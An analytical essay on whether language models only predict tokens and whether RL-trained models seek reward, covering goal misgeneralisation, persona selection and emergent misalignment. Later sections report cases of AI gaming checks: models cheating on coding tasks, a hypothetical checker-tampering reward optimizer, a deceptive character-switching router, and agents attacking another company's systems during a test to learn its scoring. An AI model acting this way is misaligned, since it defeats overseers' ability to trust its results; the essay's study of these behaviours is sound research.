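Few people state all four steps. The journalist Tyler Austin Harper goes almost directly from the first to the last in *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, an Atlantic article from June 2025. The Argument quotes him as writing that language models work "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next, and that they will never understand anything. A blog post, *ai and the man behind the curtain*, repeats Harper's sentence. It concedes that describing the models as statistically chained words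 oversimplifies them, but says the description captures the essential point.

The linguist Emily Bender gives a fuller reason. According to Gyges's critical essay *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, she and Alexander Koller defined meaning in a 2020 paper as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, where those intentions must concern something outside language. A system trained on text alone gets only the expressions, so by this definition it can't learn meaning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) built on this argument and introduced the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to what they mean.

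In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender still holds that chatbots are "only manipulating linguistic form". She offers this as an alternative to the hypothesis that they reason. On her account, a chatbot models how word forms are distributed in text and repeatedly outputs likely next words, and the people testing it mistake the result for reasoning.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan accepts much of the argument but not its conclusion. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes him as calling next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what a language model does. He adds that it is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen.

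Shanahan's version shows that the argument is missing a premise. Its first three steps establish at most that a language model only predicts tokens. The conclusion that it doesn't reason also requires the assumption that predicting tokens never involves reasoning. If continuing an unfamiliar proof correctly takes reasoning, a system that only predicts tokens could still reason.

### An output format and an activity

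The word "predict" usually implies an outcome that the prediction can be checked against. When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, we can check how often it rains on days with that forecast. A base model's probabilities are predictions in this sense, because they estimate how existing text continues.

A fine-tuned model still gives a probability for each possible next token, but it is harder to say what those probabilities predict. Suppose a model trained with RL gives "56" a probability of 0.99 after the question "What is 7 × 8?" At a temperature of 1, the generation loop will pick "56" 99% of the time. The probability predicts the model's own output only in the sense that a loaded die's weighting predicts its rolls. The Bayesian view of fine-tuning preserves more of the usual meaning of "prediction", but it applies only to training with a KL penalty.

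Every language model outputs next-token probabilities, but only because developers built the last layer that way. Critics who then describe what the model does as prediction are inferring its activity from its output format, without giving a reason.

*In defense of stochastic parrots* (2026) grants that newer training methods have made models much more capable, but argues that their basic input and output are still language. That is correct, but a mathematician who answers letters also receives and returns text. The essay also describes training as filling in a "statistical word ledger", a small database of the model's guesses. Training keeps no such record and only changes the model's weights.

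Although the essay uses the metaphor, it argues that the models are useful to millions of people and that this usefulness is what makes them harmful in schools.

### Fine-tuning as a reply

Kelsey Piper replies in The Argument that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors, because learning to predict text was only the first step in making them. Developers then trained them to follow instructions, and used reinforcement learning to make them favour accurate and satisfying answers and refuse some requests. When she asked GPT-2 to "say something incredibly racist", it treated the words as part of an article and continued with a complaint about people who use the word "racist". In her view, a base model can't even recognise the instruction as an instruction.

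Piper is right about RL, but her reply covers less of fine-tuning than she suggests. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. If a developer stopped after SFT, the model would answer questions and follow many instructions, even though it had only been trained to predict the next token. So the fact that a model answers a question instead of continuing it doesn't show that it was trained on a different objective. The claim about training is false because the later stages compare or reward whole answers.

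Fine-tuning also can't fully explain why Claude gave better answers than GPT-2 in Piper's comparison, because Claude is far larger and newer and was trained on different data. Piper used GPT-2 because she couldn't find a base model hosted online and her laptop could run only a small one. It would be better to compare a tuned model with its own base model, as Lambert did with Tülu 3 405B and Llama 3.1 405B.

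A commenter on Piper's article defended Harper, writing that language models are next-token predictors at every stage. The commenter argued that fine-tuning shifts the distribution of predictions, that the hidden part of the prompt shifts it further, and that almost all the information is already in the base model.

Base models can solve most of the problems that their RL versions solve if they get enough attempts, which gives the point about information a good deal of support. That makes it hard to accept Piper's claim that almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from work done after pretraining. But she is describing what a user sees in a single answer, where greater reliability makes a large difference.

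Every kind of training shifts a model's predictions. Pretraining shifts a random network's probabilities until the network can write French and explain photosynthesis. The commenter's point that fine-tuning shifts predictions therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning can't add abilities.

Another of Piper's arguments is weaker because a token's probability depends on the context. She asks how a machine that could only produce the likeliest token would write grammatical text that is deliberately surprising, as a chatbot can. "Refrigerator" is improbable after "The cat sat on the", but it becomes much more probable if the text before that asks for a sentence with a surprising ending. A good next-token predictor could therefore write such text too.

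She also argues from what the systems do. While she worked on her article, Claude was writing a modification for a video game she plays. When the game crashed, she told Claude that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. Claude found the screenshot, read the message and reported a fix, and the game then worked. This is evidence of ability whatever the training objective was, but it is evidence about a system in which ordinary software lets the model open files, run commands and read the results. Some critics now make this distinction too. Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* moves away from describing such systems as parrots and calls them "stochastic flocks" instead.

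### An objective and the mechanism it produces

Scott Alexander rejects a different part of the argument, the rule that a system trained only to do one thing does only that thing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), he argues that people who apply this rule confuse the process that shaped a system with the way the system works. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about having children, and a monk can use the same evolved brain to choose celibacy.

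His best example from language models is predicting line breaks in fixed-width text, which really is a next-token prediction task. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude does this. Claude has to keep track of how many characters the current line already contains. According to Astral Codex Ten, it represents the count as a position on a spiral curve in six dimensions, and compares it with other quantities by rotating one such curve against another. A separate internal feature for each position would require 100 features for a 100-character line, and the network couldn't read a single feature that grows along the line precisely enough.

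The model outputs a token probability through a process that involves counting characters and comparing lengths. The phrase "next-token prediction" describes what training rewarded, but not this process.

Alexander's reply doesn't depend on fine-tuning, so it would hold for a base model too. He also claims more than he needs. He describes predictive coding, a theory on which the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, and concludes that people are next-token predictors in much the same sense as language models. His reply would still hold if neuroscientists abandoned that theory. To refute the general rule that a system works like the process that shaped it, he needs only one clear counterexample, and evolution provides one.

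But refuting the rule doesn't show what is inside a particular language model. Alexander thinks it is probably a model of the world, like a person's, but that claim needs its own evidence, because next-token training can also produce shortcuts, such as the one networks learned on the path-star puzzle. A weaker version of the rule is also true, in that pretraining has lasting effects on a model. For example, critics could have predicted from the objective that GPT-4 would have trouble decoding improbable messages.

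Piper and Alexander reject different steps of the argument, so either could be wrong while the other was right. If developers gave up RL and preference training and released their models straight after SFT, Piper's reply would fail because all of training would be next-token prediction. Alexander's would be unaffected. If researchers found that a commercial chatbot was only an enormous table of stored replies, Alexander would still be right that objectives don't determine mechanisms, but this would no longer help defend that chatbot. Piper would still be right that its training included RL.

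Piper's reply is also easier to get around, because a critic can accept it and then argue that a model trained to win approval only wins approval, and so doesn't reason. Piper's preferred description, a machine for finding the response its creators will approve of most, almost invites this argument. Alexander's reply works against both this argument and the original one about next-token prediction, as well as the claim that models trained on rewards must be seeking reward.

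### Low-level and high-level descriptions

Millière and Buckner (2024) call the underlying mistake the "Redescription Fallacy" in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I*. People commit it when they argue that a system can't have some mental capacity simply because its operations can be described in plainer terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony, because it is a set of hammers hitting strings, and a brain couldn't think, because it is a set of firing neurons.

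To conclude that a language model can't reason because it predicts the next token, one needs evidence that no system of that kind could reason. Such evidence exists for a table of word-pair counts, which can't follow an argument because it ignores everything before the last word. For a transformer, one would have to show that no setting of the weights could carry out reasoning. Nobody has shown this for reasoning in general, although the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can compute for each token.

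Millière and Buckner argue that facts about architecture, objective, size and training data often can't settle such questions. The dispute over whether neural networks can recombine what they have learned supports their view. On a test called SCAN, a network learns commands such as "jump twice" and then has to carry out new combinations of familiar parts. Early networks did poorly, which was consistent with a long-standing argument that networks could not do this in principle. Later transformers achieved good to perfect scores, some after small changes to the architecture and others after changes to the training data or tasks.

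Behaviour alone is not enough to show intelligence either. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses like an adult because a large team has written down a good reply to everything anyone might ask it. Most philosophers agree that this machine, now usually called Blockhead, isn't intelligent. Piper's story about the video game doesn't by itself rule out stored replies, although it is hard to believe that anyone had stored the right reply to an error in her own half-finished modification.

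Memorised answers are a practical problem too. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, discuss stories that psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. GPT-3 did about as well on them as nine-year-olds, but small changes to the stories made language models do much worse. GPT-3 is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current models. It still shows that a test designed for people can mislead when given to a language model, because the model may have seen the test in its training data, while a child is unlikely to have read it. Millière and Buckner add that failing a test doesn't prove a lack of understanding either, because people also make mistakes on things they understand.

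Some researchers conclude that to show that a model represents something, they have to change something inside the model and see how its behaviour changes. Finding the information there isn't enough. If you threw wooden letters into a pond, someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond wouldn't be representing the word. The rhyme experiments on Claude met the standard, because suppressing "rabbit" inside the model changed the line that Claude wrote.

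Grzankowski and colleagues ask why people who want the "real" description of a language model stop at tokens. At a lower level, the model only multiplies and adds numbers. Almost nobody says it is just a number cruncher, because its developers adjusted that arithmetic to get tokens right. Grzankowski and colleagues think the same reasoning supports a higher-level description, because developers later adjusted the model to answer questions and give advice. They compare the model to Play-Doh, which began as wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to redesign it for children. In their view, WD-40 remains a water displacer even though many people use it as a lubricant, because the manufacturer seems never to have reformulated it for that purpose.

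This argument, like Piper's, depends on fine-tuning. It concerns what a model is for, and a change in that purpose doesn't settle whether the model reasons.

Their other argument is about explanation and would apply to a base model. One system might be trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. The first could name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but couldn't explain how to whisk an egg. "It predicts the next token" doesn't explain the difference, because it is true of both systems. A defender of the phrase could reply that the baseball system predicts the next token of *baseball* text. That is a good explanation, but it relies on what the system has learned, which the "just" in "it just predicts the next token" was supposed to exclude.

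Grzankowski and colleagues compare the claim that language models only predict the next token with the "gene's eye view" in biology, which explains evolution entirely through competition between genes. Organisms copy genes, but which genes spread depends on how whole genomes and organisms work. Likewise, a model generates text one token at a time, but the text has structure that extends over sentences and paragraphs. They support the analogy with a formal similarity between natural selection and reinforcement learning. The similarity fits RLHF and RLVR better than pretraining, which doesn't reward sampled answers.

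People tend to treat the claim that language models predict the next token and the claim that they don't understand what they write as one. But a parrot repeats sounds without predicting anything, and a system that predicts words could in principle be sensitive to their meaning. Critics can therefore drop the argument from next-token prediction and still maintain that language models lack understanding.

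### Meaning and contact with the world

Bender and Koller illustrate this position with an octopus that listens to telegraph messages between people on two islands and learns which signals tend to follow which. The people then discuss how to build a catapult out of coconuts. The octopus may know how they use the word "coconut", but it has never come across a coconut, and Bender and Koller think it could not help them build the catapult.

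The claim that language models only predict the next token has been a poor guide to their behaviour. Gyges points out that models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult. An early version of GPT-4, supposedly trained on text alone, worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested arranging the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on top.

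As a claim about meaning, the octopus argument can't fail this way, because Bender and Koller define meaning to include something outside language, so even perfect instructions wouldn't count as evidence of understanding it. Gyges calls the argument circular. That seems too harsh, since the conclusion of any valid argument follows from its premises, and the important question is whether the definition is a good one. It is plausible for "coconut" but less so for "habeas corpus" or the mathematical term "group", which people also learn almost entirely from words. But people who learn those terms have already tied many other words to experience, while a model trained only on text has not.

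Gyges also cites a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues, who found that networks trained on text and networks trained on images develop increasingly similar internal representations as they get larger. If so, text carries a lot of information about how things in the world relate to each other. A critic can accept this and still object that a model could learn how things are related without learning which things they are. For example, it might place red closer to orange than to blue, as people do, with nothing connecting the word "red" to the colour.

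Reinforcement learning on checked answers may supply some of the missing contact with things outside the text. Bender and Koller allow for this. Gyges quotes their view that a system trained on Java code and unit tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works, would have "partial grounding".

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts a list. A program runs the function on several lists and gives a reward of 1 if every result is complete and in order, even if the code is clumsy. Elegant code that loses the last item gets no reward. The training signal therefore depends on what the code does when it runs rather than on how probable the text is. The meaning of code is largely what it does, so this signal connects the model to what the text is about. Programs that check formal proofs provide something similar for mathematics.

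Gyges goes further and argues that, by Bender and Koller's standard, every model trained on such signals has access to meaning. This claim is too broad, because learning to sort lists brings a model into contact with programs but not with physical objects such as coconuts. Gyges also counts human ratings and multiple-choice exams as grounding, but a rater who has never built a catapult may prefer the wrong instructions for building one, and an exam's answer key is more text.

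A pass or fail result also carries little information, at most one bit and only 0.72 bits on average if the model passes 20% of the time. Training in which the model runs its code and reads the error messages provides much more. These messages are text too, but they come from a computer executing the code rather than from people writing about it.

Another difficulty is that ordinary RLVR seems to improve reliability more than it adds new solutions. If the model could already write a correct sorting function before its code was tested, critics can ask what testing added to its understanding of sorting. Defenders can answer that people also read about things before they try them, and that testing separates what works from what merely sounds right, but neither side's argument seems decisive.

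Images provide broader contact than unit tests, and Gyges notes that leading models have trained on them since GPT-4. A photograph with a caption at least connects "coconut" with how coconuts look. The network receives the photograph only as numbers, but the brain also receives the sight of a coconut only as nerve signals. Anyone who argues that a camera therefore provides no contact has to explain why an eye does provide it.

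Bender thinks learning a language takes more than contact with objects. In slides for a medical lecture, she points out that babies don't learn a language from television or radio alone, and that interaction is the key. In her 2026 article, she describes understanding as working out what a speaker must have been trying to convey, given what the speaker and listener know about each other. A unit test isn't trying to convey anything, so on this view RLVR gives a model contact with the world but no one to communicate with. RLHF involves people, but the model receives only a score from them.

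In the same article, Bender argues that the impression that a chatbot understands is poor evidence that it does. People make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, she argues, so they imagine one even when the text comes from a mechanical process. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that mostly used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

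This is a good reason to distrust how a conversation feels. It doesn't explain why a program passes its tests, since the computer running them doesn't imagine anything. Bender separately objects to test scores, arguing that success on a finite set of questions doesn't support any claim about reasoning unless someone can explain how the system gets its answers. Millière and Buckner also say that behaviour isn't enough, so the two sides agree more about what evidence they want than about what it will show.

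One of Bender's examples suggests what that evidence might look like. To translate "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" into French, a translator has to know that "they" refers to the police, because that determines the French pronoun. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the protestors. Bender allows that a system can often get this right from surface patterns, but argues that doing so in general requires understanding the text and the society it describes. If a model handled such sentences reliably, and experiments on its internals showed that it did so by representing who wanted what, it would meet much of her standard.

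The replies to the four-step argument do not show that any model meets the standard for understanding. The argument is bad, but its conclusion could still be true. The case against machine understanding would have to rest on grounding or on evidence about models' internal workings.

### Where the phrase is true

Whether a language model is a "next-token predictor" depends on which claim the phrase makes and which model it is about.

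| Claim | Base model | Model tuned with RL |
|---|---|---|
| It outputs a probability for every possible next token | True | True |
| All its training consisted of predicting the next token of a given text | True | False, though true of a model that stops at SFT |
| Its probabilities estimate how existing text continues | True, approximately | False in general; under a KL penalty, the ideal model estimates how good text continues |
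| It uses only statistics about which words follow which | False | False |
| It does not reason | Depends on what counts as reasoning | False if solving unfamiliar problems in steps is enough; undecided if reasoning requires a particular internal process |
| It does not grasp what its words refer to | Undecided | Undecided, with the strongest case for some grasp in code and mathematics |

The answer about word statistics comes from experiments on both kinds of model. Llama-7B finds the contents of a box by tracking positions in the prompt, and Claude counts characters to place a line break. Similar experiments could settle more of the dispute about reasoning if each side first says which internal process it would accept as reasoning. The dispute about reference is harder to settle this way. Two researchers could agree on every fact about a model's training and internals and still disagree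 about whether it knows what a coconut is, because one thinks meaning consists in how people use words and the other thinks it requires a link to something beyond words.

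## What a training objective tells us about a model's goals

Just as some argue that a model trained to predict text only predicts text, one can argue that a model fine-tuned for reward must be seeking reward. In *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, Dalvi (2025) points out that only one of the three terms in the RLHF objective directly trains a model to predict text. Dalvi concludes that language models are agents whose actions are tokens, and that they "try to choose actions that maximize their perceived reward".

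In reinforcement learning, an "agent" is whatever outputs the actions, so a language model is an agent by definition, as even a transformer with random weights would be. The claim that a model *tries* to maximise reward goes further, because it concerns how the model chooses its actions. Dalvi bases this claim mainly on how developers trained the model.

### The case that models seek reward

If training went perfectly, the model's answers to the training prompts would be indistinguishable from those of a model trying to maximize reward. RL changes the weights in whatever way raises the average reward, whether or not the developers intended the result. Dalvi cites an experiment on question answering and code in which RLHF made a model's outputs more appealing to evaluators while the model got worse at the tasks. One would expect this result from a model that had learned to pursue approval.

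The variety of tasks in modern training strengthens the case that a model could come to pursue reward. A habit that helps with sonnets doesn't help with proofs, but working out what the grader will score highly helps with both. Over thousands of kinds of task, training might strengthen that tendency more often than any particular skill. Turner (2022) accepts this possibility in *Reward is not the optimization target*, but argues against the general conclusion that RL produces models that pursue reward. Language models also learn about rewards and graders from text before their own RL begins, so RL could strengthen a concept they already have.

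Testing the claim requires a situation in which the model must choose between the reward and the task. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Suppose a coding model can either write a working program that earns no reward or earn the reward by making the checker report a pass without a program. A reward optimizer would tamper with the checker.

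### Objectives outside and inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what shaped a system from what the system aims at. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap, the paper's example, keeps water in a bottle because a designer looked for a shape that would do so, but the cap does no searching itself. Training is an optimizer in this sense, but the network it produces may not be.

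Hubinger and colleagues call the training objective the "base objective". If the trained network is itself an optimizer, they call its internal objective the "mesa-objective". Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, and once training ends, only the network's own workings determine what it does. A "behavioural objective" is one that an observer infers from a system's behaviour. Any system has one, even if it isn't an optimizer, as with a bottle cap.

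An agent could be trained with a reward for reaching a door in a maze. If every door in training is red, going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might go to a door or to a red object.

Turner objects more fundamentally to treating reward as a goal. In the essay's main example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. Each press changes the network to make the robot more likely to put trash away. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. So far, training has strengthened its responses to trash, not to the button. If the robot pressed the button, that would also train it to press buttons, which would interfere with putting trash away. Turner therefore sees no reason to expect the robot to take control of the button.

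Turner considers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and answers it with the same comparison to evolution that Astral Codex Ten uses against the claim about prediction. Turner adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded place is the only red object, for example, training selects just as strongly for going to red objects.

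Another reply relies on theorems which guarantee that certain RL algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that the theorems' conditions don't hold in practice, because an agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. Exploration is also limited in language models, though less severely, since RL can't reward tampering that a model never samples.

Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022, and now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Policy-gradient training raises the probability of a rewarded action by changing any weights that affect it, including some that played little part in the original choice. So what the network was computing when it earned the reward is only a rough guide to what it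 will learn.

### A coin at the end of the level

A simple video game shows how far a trained agent's behaviour can depart from its reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. The software can generate as many different levels as the experimenters need.

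Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agents still got through the levels competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than the reward.

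An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, so the raw scores can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that even this difference may come from the agent avoiding monsters and lava and getting stuck less often.

The reward did not favour seeking the coin over running right. Suppose that either behaviour collects the coin in 95% of ordinary levels, and that when the coin is placed at random, seeking it still succeeds 95% of the time but running right succeeds only 55% of the time. If a fraction *s* of the training levels have randomly placed coins, seeking the coin earns 0.40*s* more coins per level. This advantage is zero at *s* = 0 and 0.008 at *s* = 0.02, or eight extra coins per 1,000 levels, which can affect a long training run. Langosco and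 colleagues found that agents became much better at pursuing the coin when its position was randomised in just 2% of training levels.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was also enough, and that the agent then found coins in the rest of the level. Sometimes more variety is needed. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to go to the corner. They kept relying on location until the cheese was placed across quite a large area during training.

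When several aims would earn the same reward, other influences determine which one the network learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the reward had favoured colour over shape. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for. Agents had needed keys to earn the reward in training, and had come across keys more often than the reward.

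Langosco and colleagues found that training on one reward had given a single CoinRun agent two different aims: to be next to the wall at the end of the level and to keep moving right. The agent used one output to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. The estimate was high at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the estimate peaked just before it, but the agent kept running right and went through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far.

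"Goal" here describes behaviour. An agent can follow a rule such as "go right and jump over things" without search or an internal objective. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

The CoinRun result refutes the general rule that an agent trained on a reward will pursue that reward, or even the thing that earned it. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a CoinRun agent sees only the game's pixels, while a language model may know a good deal about reinforcement learning (RL) before its own RL starts. Turner limits the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods and notes that the essay doesn't analyse what changes when RL starts from a pretrained language model. Even a simple training method can produce a network that plans ahead, and such a network might plan to get reward.

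### Fine-tuning as the choice of a character

After pretraining, a language model can keep track of the goals of a huge range of characters without having any of those goals itself. Suppose that in a story, Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants.

The pseudonymous writer janus (2022) described language models as simulators, and Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described chatbots as playing roles. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, builds on this work. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one called the Assistant. On this account, users mostly interact with the Assistant, and its traits explain most of the system's behavior. Just as a playwright need not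 want what a villain wants, the Assistant may want things even if the network simulating it does not.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) warn in *Predictive Minds* that a predictive system can reduce its errors by changing the world to fit its predictions, as well as by predicting better. Ordinary pretraining rewards only better predictions, because the text is fixed before the model sees it. They think this could change as developers train models on the results of earlier models' actions, such as conversations with users.

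### Insecure code and what it changes

The persona account predicts that training a model on one narrow behaviour will also lead it to do whatever else the same kind of character would do. The best-known case, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who used SFT to train models on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also became toxic in reply to ordinary prompts unrelated to programming. According to Marks and colleagues, such models express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

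The wider change didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the prompts presented it as material for teaching. The models trained with the teaching prompts still learned to produce flawed code, so practice at writing it can't explain the wider change.

Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt. Take an invented example with three possible characters, in which each training example updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

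| Character | Starting probability | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | After one example | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.0005 |
| Careless | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

The malicious character starts as the least likely but becomes the most likely after three examples. But if a teacher asks for insecure code, all three characters might supply it 90% of the time. The examples then give no evidence about which character is writing, so the probabilities stay at 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

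In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in training also misbehaved in other settings, and how much they did so depended on how the cheating was framed during training.

These results are hard to explain if a model adopts its training objective as its goal. The objective in Betley and colleagues' experiment was to match examples of code, and a model that pursued only that would have no reason to threaten anyone. Turner's account explains the results better, because a change to shared weights can affect responses to unrelated prompts. It can also explain the control, since a model that answers a teacher's request is practising following instructions. But it gives less reason to expect hostility in particular.

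Other experiments support the persona account more clearly. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found an internal feature that became more active in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it reduced the bad behaviour.

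In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model wrote in German when told to respond as Pangolin. No German answer had earned a reward, so the behaviour must have come from what the model had learned about the character.

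Marks and colleagues caution that features retained from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features formed during fine-tuning. If so, current methods of studying a model's internals will overstate the evidence that fine-tuning only selects among existing characters.

### Preferences outside the Assistant's replies

Marks and colleagues tested whether a model's goals belong only to the Assistant or also affect other text the model writes. In their test, a *user* says they will toss a coin and ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a dice problem if it lands heads, or to write a program to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The text stopped just before the user reported the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, Claude tended to favour the outcome that led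 to the task it preferred. The base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

Fine-tuning had therefore changed predictions about an event that the Assistant doesn't control. This counts against the strictest form of the persona account, on which the tuned model still only predicts text. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations:

- On the "operating system" view, the network has no goals of its own, and some of the Assistant's traits have leaked into other text.
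- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster that wears the Assistant as a mask, the network has acquired preferences itself.
- On the "narrative" view, the model has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.

Tuned models usually behave much like base models when they write outside a conversation. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without the usual conversation format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as a line in a data file and completed the file. This is modest evidence that the network isn't pursuing goals of its own behind the assistant character, since such goals might have shown up here. But a network that had learned to act on them only in conversations would have behaved the same way.

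Marks and colleagues also describe a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies about knowing them. Or it could usually play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is honest when he says he doesn't know. The system as a whole still deceives the user, but studying each character separately would not reveal the deception.

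Heavier reinforcement learning could weaken the persona account. Chess networks such as Leela become superhuman through self-play, with no human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues accept that much longer post-training would give language models more opportunity to develop goals that don't come from human characters. They say they didn't notice personas becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuition rather than a measurement. A LessWrong commenter on *the persona selection model* calls this question especially important and points to a forecast in which training for agency comes to use more computing power than pretraining.

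### Functions without goals

Training could also give parts of a network a purpose without giving the network a goal. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a paper on the problem of meaning, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model's internal states can acquire functions through training, and that fine-tuning can change those functions.

This idea of function comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive. It has this function without wanting anything. Similarly, an internal state of a network could have the function of tracking something if training kept the state because it tracked that thing.

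Suppose a base model has a feature that responds to the symptoms of measles. Pretraining kept the feature because it helped predict medical text, including text by people who were wrong about measles. If developers then fine-tune the model by rewarding correct diagnoses, training keeps or strengthens the feature because it helps identify the disease. The feature might respond to the same words, with almost the same weights, but it would now have a different function.

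Fine-tuning changes what counts as a mistake. A base model that continues a quack's pamphlet with a false claim about measles is doing what pretraining selected it to do, but a fine-tuned model that gives a patient the same claim is failing at what fine-tuning selected it to do. This difference can't be seen from the models' outputs alone, because it depends on how each was trained.

CoinRun is a difficult case for this view. Training kept an internal signal that responded to the end of the level, where the coin always was. One could say that the signal's function was to find the coin and that it malfunctioned when the coin moved, or that its function was to find the end of the level and that it worked perfectly. The training history supports both descriptions equally, because the coin and the end of the level were always in the same place. A reward can give a state a definite function only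 if training includes cases that separate what the developers care about from whatever usually accompanies it.

### Where the predictions differ

The accounts agree about most ordinary answers. They come apart when the experimenter changes the reward, the setting or the framing.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model seeks reward | It gives up the task when it can get the reward another way | It reliably chooses the task over the reward |
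| Reward builds habits and other aims | It pursues whatever went with reward in training, even when that no longer pays | It seeks reward by new means across unrelated tasks |
| Fine-tuning selects a character | Training spreads to what the same character would do, and framing changes the spread | A stable aim appears that fits no character and ignores the framing |
| Training gives states functions | What counts as an error changes, with no particular change in behaviour | Mainly philosophical arguments that training history can't fix a function |

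More than one account could be true of the same model. Fine-tuning could select a character, strengthen some of its habits and give old features new functions. The character could even seek reward, since pretraining text includes stories and papers about AI systems that do.

A model's cheating in tests is poor evidence for any single explanation of why it cheats. A forum post, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, objects that people use the term both for a model that games its task and for training that rewarded the wrong thing. It criticises a paper that explains the problem with examples of faulty rewards, then shows language models cheating at chess without examining their training. The post speculates that training a model to be eager to satisfy people could make it game more tasks, even if the training conversations offered no chance to cheat.

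In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents which had attacked another company's systems during a test seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. We would expect this from agents that seek reward. But it could also be a habit, if finding out how their work was checked had often helped in training, or the behaviour of a character who is anxious to do well. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by convincing similar agents that nobody will score a task, while leaving the scoring program where they can find it. An agent that seeks only the score would have no reason to look at the program, while one with a habit of finding out how its work is checked might open it anyway.
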